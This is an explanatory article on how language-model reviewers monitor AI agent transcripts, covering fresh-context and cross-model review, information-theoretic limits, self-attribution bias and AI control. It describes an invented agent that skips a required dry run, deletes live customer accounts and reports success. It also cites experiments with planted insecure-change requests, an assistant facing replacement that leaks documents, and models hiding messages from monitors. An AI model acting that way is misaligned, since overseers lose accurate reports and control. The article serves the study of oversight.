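# Separate-model and fresh-context reviewers of agent transcripts

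## What does a reviewer of an agent's transcript see, and in what sense is it independent?

An AI agent is a language model running inside a program that lets it run commands, edit files, query a database or click through a website until it has finished a task. Each run leaves a transcript of the instructions, the tool calls, what the tools returned and the agent's own text. Papers also call this a trajectory, a trace or a log. A single run can contain hundreds of tool calls, more than most people will read, so developers have a language model check the transcript for errors, harm or broken rules. In this role, the model is called a reviewer, judge or monitor.

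The reviewer can be the model that did the work, in the same conversation or a new one, or it can be a different model. Developers hope that a reviewer with some separation from the work will catch mistakes the agent missed. Whether it does depends on how the reviewer is separated from the agent and on what the transcript contains.

### How a run becomes a transcript

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, a note on which folders and network connections the agent may use, and the user's request. The model then either writes a final message to the user or requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. Codex runs each requested call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again, until the model writes a final message.

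An observation is a tool's output as recorded in the transcript. Observations are the agent's only view of the files and databases it is changing. Bolin points out that the main product of a run is often the code on the user's machine rather than the closing message. Yet the closing message ends the cycle, and nothing in the loop itself compares it with the code.

In an invented example, a company tells an agent to delete old test accounts from its customer database, but to do a dry run first. The dry run lists the accounts the command would delete, without deleting them. The agent skips this step and runs the deletion. The tool prints "412 rows deleted" and the agent reports success, but 12 of those accounts belonged to live customers.

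Anyone with the transcript can see that the agent skipped the dry run, because the instruction asks for one and no dry-run command comes before the deletion. But the transcript doesn't show that the deletion included twelve customers. The tool would have printed the same "412 rows deleted" if all 412 had been test accounts. A careful reader could call the run reckless and suspect damage, but could not confirm it.

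### What the transcript leaves out

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome, which is the final state of the environment. For example, a flight-booking agent may end by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The environment state here means the files, databases, accounts and screens as they are when the run ends, whether or not the transcript shows them.

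The transcript shows the state of the environment only where the agent inspected it. If the agent lists a table after changing it, for example, that listing becomes part of the transcript. The agent's choices therefore determine how much evidence a reviewer has, and a careless agent tends to leave little. In the deleted-accounts case, the dry run would have printed the list of accounts, perhaps including a few recognisable customers. By skipping it, the agent broke a rule and also removed the reviewer's best chance of seeing the harm.

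Not even all of a run's text reaches the reviewer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps a fairly full record. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, it writes each message, tool use and result to a plain text file on the user's machine. It also saves copies of files before it edits them, but it cannot do the same for databases and other remote systems, so these copies would not have helped with the 412 accounts. When the agent delegates part of the work to a subagent (a helper with its own conversation), only a summary comes back to the main conversation, so a reviewer that gets only the main conversation will not see the subagent's tool calls.

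The record of the agent's reasoning is even less complete. Codex keeps the model's reasoning between steps as a short summary plus an encrypted block that only OpenAI's server can decrypt. Anthropic's developer documentation describes the visible reasoning of its models as a summary, never the raw chain of thought, and many of the models return no reasoning text unless the developer asks for it. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, the reasoning field on Claude Opus 5 is empty by default. An outside reviewer may therefore know that the agent reasoned before it deleted the accounts without knowing whether it considered the dry run. Any reasoning the reviewer can see is part of the agent's narration, which is what the agent wrote about itself in the transcript, including its explanations and final report.

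Long runs also lose material through compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, and when a conversation approaches that limit, the program replaces it with a shorter version. In Claude Code, this summary keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code but may drop detailed instructions from early in the conversation. A reviewer that receives the compacted conversation instead of the full log might not see the request for a dry run, so the deletion would look like an ordinary command that did what it should.

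### Four arrangements of review

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, compared several ways of asking a model to judge an action, and they held the action fixed while they changed its place in the conversation. Their set-ups, together with the use of another model, give four arrangements in rising order of separation:

1. The model rates its action in the same turn. The prompt asks it to write a code patch, say, and then to score that patch from 1 to 10, all in one response.
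2. The model answers a follow-up question in the same conversation. The patch stands in the model's own earlier message, and the user now asks for a score. This is convenient and cheap, since the provider can reuse the computation it has already done on the conversation.
3. The same model reviews in a fresh context. A new session receives the patch inside a user's message, as outside material to assess, with no sign in the layout that the model wrote it.
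4. A different model reviews. It has other weights (the numbers that training sets and that determine how a model responds), and it may come from the same developer or from another.

A model is reviewing itself whether it rates its action in the same turn or in answer to a follow-up question. The case against self-review rests largely on what Khullar and colleagues call self-attribution bias, a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

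"Fresh context" has a looser meaning in practice than in that experiment. Anthropic's *Best practices* for Claude Code recommends a reviewer in a fresh context that gets only the changed lines of code and the criteria, not the reasoning behind the change. That reviewer has both a new conversation and less to read than the agent, so if it does better, either could be the cause. A new session is also not always blank. Claude Code starts each one by loading a file of standing instructions and notes it saved during earlier sessions, so a mistaken belief can pass from the agent to its reviewer. A subagent can also begin as a fork, with a copy of the whole conversation so far, in which case its context is not fresh.

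Trusted monitoring is a special form of the fourth arrangement used in research on AI control, which studies how to get useful work safely from a model that may be trying to subvert its safeguards. A weaker model reviews the work of a stronger model that may deceive its developers. The Alignment Forum's *Untrusted monitoring* requires that developers have specific reason to believe the weaker model is honest. *Back to Basics* (2026) describes the reviewer's usual output as a suspicion score.

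Whether the reviewer may inspect the environment is a separate choice in all four arrangements. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a passive judge, which decides from the text it receives, with an active one, which can reread files, query a database or run code before it decides. This access does not depend on how separate the reviewer is from the agent. For example, an agent answering a follow-up question may still have its tools and could query the customer database, while a model from a rival company, which shares nothing with the agent, may have only the transcript.

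### Independence of context, of weights and of evidence

You and colleagues write the passive judge as a function:

ŷ = J(x, C)

Here x is the thing under review, C is whatever else the judge receives (criteria, reference answers, instructions) and ŷ is the verdict. For an agent's run, x is the transcript. The notation helps separate three things that people often conflate when they call a reviewer independent.

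With independence of context, the judge is still the same model J, but the action is no longer presented as J's own earlier message at the end of a conversation in which it has already settled on a plan. With independence of weights, J is a different model, which reads the same transcript with different tendencies and different gaps in its knowledge. With independence of evidence, the reviewer obtains an observation that is in neither x nor C and that did not depend on what the agent chose to look up.

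In the deleted-accounts case, a fresh session of the same model didn't make the decision to skip the dry run, so it may be more likely to object to it. A different model may notice the missing step if the agent's model tends to overlook such steps. Neither reviewer has the list of deleted accounts. Querying last night's backup would produce it, and the agent could have done that itself.

Teaching material sometimes blurs the difference. UT Austin's *Sequential subagents*, a set of course slides from 2026, holds that a fresh context brings independence only when the instructor of the second agent limits its evidence and its role. "Evidence" there means a selection: the reviewer gets the changed code and not the builder's account of it. That can be a good idea, since an account can mislead, but it takes material away and adds no new observation. The slides also offer a rule for when a second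 agent is worth its cost:

probability of an independent find × cost of a miss > cost of the review

According to the slides, the probability of an independent find also approaches zero if the second agent gets the same story and does the same work. This is a rule of thumb with no measurements behind it. "Approaches zero" is about right for the twelve customers, but probably too strong for faults like the skipped dry run, which a better reader could find in the transcript. It is still unknown how much independence of context and of weights helps when the evidence stays the same, and only experiments can measure this.

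### Measures of a reviewer's accuracy

Those experiments use a few standard measures for their results. Suppose a reviewer reads 200 transcripts, 40 from faulty runs and 160 from clean ones.

| | Faulty runs | Clean runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer flags the run | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Reviewer passes the run | 10 | 140 | 150 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Recall is the share of faulty runs that the reviewer flags: 30 of 40, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean runs that it flags: 20 of 160, or 12.5%. Precision is the share of flags that are right: 30 of 50, or 60%. F1 combines precision and recall in a single number, their harmonic mean:

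F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

Recall means little without the false-alarm rate, because a reviewer that flags every run has perfect recall. Anthropic cautions that if a developer asks a reviewer to look for gaps, it tends to come back with a few even where nothing is wrong.

Precision and F1 also depend on how common faults are in the test set. If the same reviewer, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, checks 40 faulty runs among 4,000 clean ones, it raises 500 false alarms alongside its 30 correct flags. Precision drops to about 6% and F1 to about 0.11. A high proportion of faulty runs can also inflate F1. On a test set where half the runs are faulty, a reviewer that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.67, the same as the reviewer in the table, even though its flags don't distinguish faulty runs from clean ones.

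Many reviewers give a score instead of a yes or no, and someone then has to choose the score at which a run is flagged. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a scoring reviewer without choosing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen faulty run gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. If three faulty runs score 9, 6 and 4 and three clean runs score 5, 3 and 2, the faulty run scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, and a reviewer that scores every faulty run above every clean one gets 1.

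AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the same reviewer becomes more lenient and lowers every score by two points, its AUROC is still 0.89. But a developer who flags every run scoring 6 or higher will now catch only one of the three faulty runs instead of two.

All of these measures depend on knowing which runs are faulty, which can be hard to decide for agents. Suppose someone labels the deleted-accounts run by checking the database for lost customers. A reviewer that flags the run because the agent skipped the dry run gets credit for a correct flag, although it knew nothing of the twelve customers. On another run, where the agent also skipped the dry run but happened to delete only test accounts, the same reviewer's equally sensible objection counts as a false alarm.

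## What can a second reader add when the text is the same?

A second reader, whether a fresh session of the same model or a different model, works from the same transcript as the first reviewer. Information theory limits what any reader can learn from it. Many reviewers learn much less than that limit allows, so a second reader can find some of what the first one missed.

### The ceiling

Let H be 1 if a run did harm and 0 if it did not. Let X be the run's transcript and V the reviewer's verdict. The reviewer has nothing from the run except X, so V depends only on X and on chance, such as the randomness with which a language model picks its words. Harm can affect the verdict only through the transcript:

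H → X → V

For any chain of this kind, the data-processing inequality holds:

I(H;V) ≤ I(H;X)

I stands for mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The formula means that the verdict cannot contain more information about harm than the transcript does. This limit doesn't depend on the reader's ability, so it applies to the agent itself, a fresh session, a rival company's model and a human expert.

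It also applies to a reviewer that builds on another's work. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) proves a version of this for systems in which one language model passes notes to another. Anyone with the full text could write the same notes and then use them as the second model would, so the lowest error rate achievable from the full text is never higher than the lowest achievable from the notes. For the same reason, giving a second reviewer the first reviewer's comments along with the transcript does not reduce the lowest error rate it could achieve.

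The ceiling can also be put in terms of accuracy, as Xu (2026) does in *The Oversight Gap*. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the harmful runs that the reviewer flags and the harmless runs that it passes, so guessing scores 50%. For any reader of a single transcript,

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV

TV is the total variation distance between the transcripts of harmful runs and those of harmless runs. It is 0 if both kinds of run produce each transcript equally often, and 1 if no transcript could come from both. Suppose the agent skips the dry run in 80% of harmful runs and 30% of harmless ones, and the transcripts do not differ in any other useful way. TV is then 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, and no reader can score above 75%. A reader that flags every run with a skipped dry run scores 75%, because it catches 80% of the harmful runs and passes 70% of the harmless ones.

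If a harmful and a harmless run leave identical transcripts, every reader flags both at the same rate. Mohammadi (2026) confirmed this in *trajectory-judge* on a simulated support desk, where a judge gave both runs the same verdict in all 151 pairs that looked the same to it.

In the deleted-accounts case, suppose a company has 100 runs with the same transcript, down to the line "412 rows deleted", and ten of them removed live accounts. The best estimate any reader can give for each run is a 10% chance that it removed live accounts. This estimate has an average squared error of 0.09, compared with 0.10 for always answering 0% and 0.25 for always answering 50%. A reader that flags 30 of the 100 runs will catch, on average, three of the ten harmful ones, the same as if it had picked 30 at random.

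The highest accuracy a reader can reach depends on the question as well as the transcript. For example, a reader can be right every time about whether the agent skipped the dry run.

Xu tested whether nine language models could detect when an assistant that serves several customers answers one customer with another's data. The models read the request and the answer, then judged whether the answer was a leak. In one condition, correct and leaked values came from the same pool of plausible values, so the text contained no clue, and all nine models scored about 50%. When given the option to answer that they could not verify the case, they took it only 12.6% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B approved 98% of the leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the clean answers. As a second reviewer, Sonnet 4 would catch many leaks that Llama had passed, but this would not show skill at detecting leaks, because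 Sonnet 4 blocked clean answers at about the same rate.

*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) uses the inequality to argue that nobody can tell from an agent's written output, without the log of its tool calls, whether it followed an instructed procedure such as opening files one at a time. That follows only if the output carries no information about the procedure, and the paper's own preliminary test suggests that it carried some. Language models sorted the sessions into three categories with 40–53% accuracy on average, where uniform guessing gives about 33%, though the test covered only 29 pairs of sessions.

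### Why most readers fall short of it

The ceiling describes a reader that extracts everything the transcript contains. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, developed a measure for readers that cannot. Let R be the set of prediction rules that a particular reader is able to apply. Each rule f looks at a transcript and gives a probability to each outcome. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the average surprise under its best rule:

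U_R(H|X) = min over f in R of the average of −log₂ f(H|X)

Here f(H|X) is the probability that the rule gave to what actually happened. Usable information is the reduction in this uncertainty when the reader receives the transcript:

I_R(X→H) = U_R(H) − U_R(H|X)

Suppose half of all runs are harmful. Without a transcript, a reader has one bit of uncertainty about whether a run was harmful. A reader that can always tell from the transcript has no uncertainty left, so it gets one bit of usable information. A reader whose best rule is right 80% of the time still has 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so it gets only 0.28 bits from the same text. If R includes every possible rule, usable information equals the mutual information I(H;X). A reader that knows how common harm is can never get more than that.

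Xu and colleagues use encryption as their example. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the original, because someone with unlimited computing power could decode it. But the message has almost no usable information for an ordinary reader until someone decrypts it. Processing can therefore create usable information, although it cannot create mutual information. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trace the apparent conflict to the classical theory's assumption that observers have unlimited computing power.

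This can also happen in an agent's transcript, for example when the agent runs a command encoded as a long string of letters and digits. One reviewer might skip the string, while another decodes it and finds a deletion. A note from the reviewer who decoded it makes the fault obvious to later reviewers, even though the deletion was in the transcript all along. So one reviewer's comments can help the next without raising the limit on what can be found from the transcript alone.

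The shortfall can be large even when the task looks trivial. In another condition of the leak test, every leaked value was of the wrong type, as when the assistant gives a blood group as a delivery address. A 20-line program that checks whether the value belongs to the requested field scored 100%. The nine language models averaged 60.9%, and the best reached 70%. Xu added one sentence to the prompt asking whether the value was of the right kind for the field. Among the seven models tested both ways, the average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. The same sentence made no difference where the text contained no clue. Newer models may spot the wrong type without being asked, but they could not do any better where there was no clue.

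Tran and Kiela found a similar pattern when they damaged the text. They gave Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, questions that require four linked facts, and replaced some of the text with random tokens (words or pieces of words). With 30% of the tokens replaced, a single pass by the model answered more questions correctly than a chain of calls with the same total reasoning budget. With 70% replaced, the chain did clearly better. It gained no such lead when they deleted tokens instead. The task was question answering rather than review, but the result shows that a second stage of processing can recover something a single reading loses, at least when the text is misleading.

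### Knowledge in the reader's weights

A model with more knowledge from training still cannot exceed the ceiling, because the ceiling already assumes a reader that knows how often runs with each possible transcript do harm. That knowledge can help the model interpret the transcript, but it adds no evidence about this particular run. Training fixes the model's weights before the run, and they are the same whether or not the run does harm.

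A reviewer that knows little about customer databases might put the risk of harm at 1% or 60% for each of the 100 identical deletions. One that knows how often companies mislabel live accounts as test accounts might estimate close to 10%. But it cannot use general knowledge about databases to pick out the ten harmful runs.

Xu also built a version of the leak test in which the models lacked only one piece of knowledge. Every leaked answer contained the same ordinary-looking value, which Xu had chosen in advance, and no clean answer did. A reader that knew the value would have scored 100%, but the language models averaged 49.8% because nothing about the value looked wrong.

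The same issue arises when a judge checks a text without seeing its sources. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, describe a judge's world knowledge as a partial and unreliable second channel of information. In one of their examples, an assistant told a user that its sources did not give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. Without the sources, the judge found nothing wrong in three runs. Once it had them, it pointed to the passage that gave a price range. The judge would not have known what that passage said from general knowledge of building costs.

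Kumar and colleagues also compared three judges on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of labelled claims. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. Without the source, the judges' balanced accuracy ranged from 56.5% to 58.7%. With the source, it ranged from 77.5% to 79.5%, so the worst judge with the source beat the best without it. Most of their theory's numerical predictions failed, but this comparison does not depend on them.

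### Three causes of a missed fault

A reviewer may miss a fault because of bias, because it lacks skill or attention, or because the evidence is absent. A different reader can catch faults missed for the first two reasons.

A biased reviewer can recognise a fault but tends to excuse it, as in self-attribution bias. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) gives some evidence that models have abilities they do not apply to their own work. On two sets of maths problems, models used words that signal a correction far more often when an error came from outside than when it appeared in their own answer, a difference of 179.5% on one set and 73.6% on the other. Words such as "But" and "However" could also prompt a model to correct its own error, which suggests that it had the ability but had not used it.

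Lack of skill or attention is a different problem. A reviewer may fail to connect the instruction to do a dry run with the deletion two hundred tool calls later, or may not know that a certain command deletes data. Another model might do better, and so might the same model if asked a more specific question.

A model might sometimes monitor its own reasoning better than a different model would. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) study monitors that read a model's reasoning to predict whether its output will have some property, such as cheating on a test. They divide a monitor's error into an "information gap" and an "elicitation error". The information gap is the monitor's failure to work out from the reasoning what the model will output. The elicitation error is the error the monitor would still make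 in judging the output if it could see the output. They expect elicitation error to be the main problem with current models. But if a model hid messages in its reasoning, the information gap could become the larger problem, and the model itself might be the best monitor because it could interpret the hidden messages.

Absent evidence is the reason no reader can identify the twelve live customers, however long it thinks.

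Adding more readers is a poor way to find out whether evidence is absent. All nine models did badly at spotting values of the wrong type, although the clue was visible in the text. Xu made a related mistake with an earlier version of the leak test. Two leading language models examined all 40 of its question types and agreed that the text contained no clue to a leak, but a simple statistical test then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. Several of the experiment's findings no longer held after Xu fixed the flaw that both models had missed.

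### The floor under the miss rate

The share of harm that leaves no trace sets a floor under the number of misses. Suppose 20% of harmful runs leave no trace of the harm in the transcript, and a reader misses 30% of the rest. Its overall miss rate is

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.44

or 44%. A perfect reader still misses 20%, unless it also flags harmless runs that look the same. The most that better reading can gain is therefore 24 percentage points. How much of this a second reviewer gains depends on how often it misses the same visible faults as the first.

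If a is the share of harmful runs that leave no trace and m is the reader's miss rate on the rest, the overall miss rate is a + (1 − a)m. As a rough guide, halving the larger of the two numbers lowers the overall rate more, assuming the reader does equally well on faults that become visible when a falls. In the example, halving m from 30% to 15% lowers the overall rate from 44% to 32%, while halving a from 20% to 10% lowers it only to 37%. For a better reader that misses 10% of visible faults, the overall rate is 28%, which falls to 24% if m is halved and to 19% if a is halved. As models become better readers, developers should therefore gain more from recording better evidence than from improving the reader further.

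A reader can get below the floor on missed harmful runs by flagging runs it has no specific reason to suspect. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs are harmful, and ten of those have the same transcript as 90 harmless runs. A perfect reader that passes all 100 runs with that transcript catches 40 of the 50 harmful runs and raises no false alarms. If it flags all 100, it catches every harmful run but raises 90 false alarms, and only 36% of its flags are correct.

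Checking all the lookalikes may still be worthwhile. If one run in ten is harmful, it saves money when a missed deletion costs more than ten times as much as a check, provided the check comes in time to undo the damage. An answer of "10%" is therefore useful because the company can use it to decide which backups to inspect, even though it can't settle any one case. But if the untraced harm looks like most of the company's ordinary runs, the reader would have to flag nearly everything.

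### When the reader can look elsewhere

The argument holds only while the transcript is the reviewer's sole source of information about the run. A reviewer that can query a database, run a test or search the web obtains a new observation, O. Its ceiling is then

I(H;X,O) = I(H;X) + I(H;O|X)

The last term is what the observation adds for someone who already has the transcript, and it depends on what the reviewer looks up. Checking last night's backup would settle the deleted-accounts case, but counting the deleted rows again would add nothing.

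You et al. distinguish two kinds of evidence that a passive judge may lack: the environment state and outside facts, such as whether a recommended drug dose matches current prescribing guidance. A reviewer with a search engine may be able to check the dose without access to the agent's environment, but it could not find the twelve customers by searching.

Running a check works better than imagining its result. Xu asked models to imagine how the assistant would have answered if another customer's data had been present, and then to compare the two answers. They scored 50.4%. They averaged 90.0% when they were given an answer from an actual second run and the same comparison rule. The second run supplied evidence that the first transcript did not contain.

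Two reviewers may also differ in the best accuracy they can reach because they receive different parts of the record, as when compaction removes an instruction from one reviewer's copy. An agent reviewing its own work may still have reasoning that is hidden from other reviewers. If the transcript includes every tool call and observation, this reasoning adds no evidence about accidental damage to the database, because the agent knew the database only through those observations. The reasoning could still show whether the agent meant to do damage. The agent may therefore be able to judge its own intent more accurately than another reviewer could, though it may also have a stronger reason to conceal the answer.

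## Does the same model review better in a fresh context?

After the agent has deleted the 412 accounts, the company can ask it in the same conversation whether the deletion was safe, or give the transcript to a new session of the same model and ask there. Both answers come from the same weights and nearly the same evidence, so if the new session judges better, it is probably because the deletion appears there as outside material rather than as the model's own earlier turn.

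Experiments mostly show that a model reviews better in a fresh context, most clearly when it is judging something it has just produced. But the clearest results come from short tasks, and in a test on finished code and documents, fresh-context review was not reliably better than a single self-review.

### The same action in two places

Khullar and colleagues compared the ratings models gave an action in the same turn, after a follow-up question, and in a new context. They say they tested ten models but name eleven, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-5.

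Two of their datasets involve code. In one, models wrote patches for issues from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and rated how correct each patch was on a ten-point scale. The project's own tests then showed which patches worked. In the other, the researchers planted requests for insecure changes in code comments, written as if by a maintainer. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed these requests, then asked it how risky each patch was and whether to approve it.

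The other two main datasets put the model at a simulated computer. One has 200 written scenarios with phishing emails, fake technical support and malware pop-ups, mixed with legitimate notifications. In the other, an assistant that is about to be replaced handles a company's email and can forward confidential documents to outsiders.

On code correctness, the AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated its patches in a new context, 0.92 when it rated them after a follow-up question and 0.89 when it rated them in the same turn. This means that when one working and one failing patch were picked at random, the model rated the failing one higher about 1% of the time in a new context, 8% after a follow-up question and 11% in the same turn. In the last two settings, scores rose more for failing patches than for working ones, which made the two harder to tell apart. The 0.99 also suggests that the failing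 patches were easy to recognise, so the figures may not carry over to harder code.

In one of the security settings, a model was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the conversation presented the patch as its own. In the email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a document leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new context, but at 0 when the leak was presented as its own action. Such reversals were uncommon, but opposite reversals were five to ten times rarer. The computer-use results exclude cases where the model refused to accept that it had taken the harmful action or substituted a safer action.

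An earlier version of the work, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, found the same pattern with actions the models had not chosen. After the researchers forced models to click a phishing link, the models rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

Telling a model who wrote the code made little difference to its ratings. Khullar and colleagues showed models insecure patches in a new context and told them that they had written the patches, that another model had, or nothing about the author. Each model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point across the three conditions. In a post about the research, Khullar and colleagues write that the models also showed little leniency towards their own work when the patches were unlabelled. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following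 Revision*, found a similar result with four models that revised text. So a new session may remove most of the bias even though the weights are the same.

Stated authorship matters in some other tasks. *Who Flips?* (2026) tested whether an argument would make a model change its answer to a question. On average, models changed their answers 7.1 percentage points more often when told that the argument was their own from an earlier session than when they saw it anonymously, and all seven models showed an increase. Perhaps a claim of authorship affects a model more when it is deciding which view to hold than when it is looking for a flaw in code. In either case, a developer loses nothing by leaving the claim out of the reviewer's prompt.

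Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before it rated the risk of code, and more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias either.

### Why tests on fixed examples miss the bias

Developers often run off-policy tests, in which a reviewer judges a fixed set of labelled examples that people or other models produced. In an on-policy test, the model reviews its own actions, as an agent does when it checks its own work.

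Self-attribution bias was strongest on-policy, when the model rated output it had generated itself. In off-policy tests, where another model's patches were placed in the assistant's turn, the AUROC on code correctness was 0.99 for both same-turn ratings and follow-up questions, as high as in a new context. A developer who tested this way would conclude that a follow-up question was as good as a fresh session.

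The developer might also choose the wrong threshold. Suppose a reviewer gives other models' failing patches an average score of 3, and the developer decides to flag everything below 6. If the reviewer gives its own failing patches an average of 6, many of them will pass. The test accurately measured how the reviewer scores other models' patches, but in use the reviewer would be scoring its own.

Khullar and colleagues are inconsistent about which model produced the AUROC figures. They name Claude Sonnet 4 as the monitor in their text, but the plot's caption describes GPT-5 rating its own code on-policy and Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's code off-policy. If the caption is right, the two tests differ in which model reviews as well as in whether it reviews its own work, so some of the gap could be a difference between GPT-5 and Sonnet 4. This doesn't affect the drop from 0.99 to 0.89 within the on-policy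 test. Khullar and colleagues also had models rate their own and each other's patches, and found the largest shifts when a model rated its own, which is separate evidence that the bias is mainly on-policy.

Off-policy tests sometimes show the bias too. All 200 computer-use scenarios were off-policy, yet ratings still shifted when the conversation presented the actions as the model's own. The direction of the shift varied on essays about ethical dilemmas, which were also off-policy. In Khullar and colleagues' ranking of ten models by average shift, three were more lenient toward essays presented as their own and seven were harsher.

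The experiments also differ from real agent runs. They used simple prompts and short conversations, and they didn't test what happens over many turns or after compaction. In the computer-use settings, the models may have inferred that the actions were not their own. The newest model in the study was GPT-5, from August 2025, so the size of the bias in late-2026 agents is unknown.

### The self-correction blind spot

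Research on whether models can correct themselves is older than research on agents that review their own runs. Studies from 2023 and 2024 found that models often failed to improve their reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes made it worse. But these studies did not always show whether a model failed to notice the error or noticed it and did not act on it.

*Self-Correction Bench* separates the two by planting the same error in two places. In one version the user asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user asks the question and the model's own reply already contains "The answer is 3", which the model may continue. The blind spot compares how often the model still arrives at the right answer:

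blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

If a model recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 20% of its own, its blind spot is 1 − 0.20/0.80, or 75%. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open-source models without special training in reasoning. Among closed models, it was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

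The benchmark paper attributes this to training data. In the ordinary instruction datasets it examined, the typical example contained no words that signal a correction. In two of the three collections of text from reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 to 170 such words. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from reasoning models reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Adding "Wait" after the error, without any training, reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average across the models.

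Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none. One of them, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, recovered from 91.6% of its own errors on a set of school maths problems and from 88.9% of the user's. A difference in tasks may explain why more reasoning did not reliably reduce self-attribution bias in the review experiments. There the model has to grade a finished action, while in the benchmark it is still working out an answer and can change course.

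This difference also makes the 64.5% a poor estimate of what self-review misses, because nobody asked the models to check their work. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) put a wrong step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's reasoning and told it to audit the solution. They then repeated the instruction with the same step presented as a user message, a tool's output or an entry in the system's memory. With the best of these labels, models explicitly rejected the step more often, by up to 93 percentage points depending on the model and task. The gain was significant in 10 of 12 settings, though each had only 30 problems.

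The two reasoning models in this test gained less. The first, gpt-oss-20B, already rejected 76.7% of the errors in its own reasoning and did not improve significantly under any label. The second, Qwen3-30B, improved significantly only when the error appeared as a memory.

Relabelling did not make the models' final answers more accurate, because they had often already worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong step. That may be good enough for someone who only wants the answer, but a reviewer that works around an error without reporting it has failed at its job.

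All these errors were planted. *Self-Correction Bench* also showed models errors they had made themselves and left uncorrected, presented as outside text. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This is a lower bound on the errors they had the knowledge to catch, since a model may not use knowledge it has. The gain is still much smaller than the 64.5% suggests. A model that gets a calculation wrong because it misunderstands the problem will probably misunderstand it again in a new session, which is the main argument for trying a different model.

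### Cross-Context Review

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested fresh sessions on longer pieces of work. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 artifacts, ten each of Python code, technical documents and presentation scripts. Five errors were then planted in each artifact, such as a working-day calculator that counted Saturdays. The same model reviewed the artifacts in four ways, with three runs of each. The table gives the F1 scores in per cent.

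| Reviewer | What it received | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | Artifact only | 37.2 | 25.0 | 23.7 | 28.6 |
| Single self-review | Full history | 25.7 | 28.6 | excluded | 27.1 |
| Subagent | Artifact and original request | 23.8 | 20.8 | 26.9 | 23.8 |
| Second self-review | Full history and first review | 18.7 | 22.5 | 23.9 | 21.7 |

The fresh session did better than a second review in the same session, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004). It was not reliably better than a single self-review, which had slightly higher recall. The gap between 28.6% and 27.1% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). The fresh session's lead over the subagent, which also had the original request, fell just short of significance (p = 0.057).

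The fresh session came first only in run 1, where it was far ahead. The first version of the paper made stronger claims. It tested only that run but stated that the ranking held in all three.

The second version also excludes the third run of the single self-review. Song found that 92% of that run's findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so nobody could confirm that they were the model's unedited output. The run had the lowest score of the three, 19.4%. With it included, the fresh session would beat all three alternatives at the usual significance level. Without it, the fresh session still beats a second self-review at that level, but not a single self-review or a subagent. Song describes the remaining runs as unverified.

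Other features of the experiment make even the surviving result hard to interpret. The same-session reviewers wrote in Korean, like the artifacts, while the fresh session and the subagent wrote in English. Writing in English may have helped the model reason, but it may also have lowered the scores, because the program that matched findings to the planted errors compared them with Korean descriptions. Song also ran all four kinds of review through Claude Code's tool for launching independent sessions, so it is unclear how closely the self-reviews resemble a real follow-up question.

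A follow-up study, *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026), tested whether a second round of fresh review helps, using the same 30 artifacts and keeping nearly all the reviews in Korean. A single fresh review had an F1 of 0.376, which is higher than in the first study because of a revised matching program. With a second round, F1 fell to 0.293 when the reviewer saw its earlier questions, 0.303 when it saw those questions with answers from an author session, and 0.263 when it started again with nothing from the first round.

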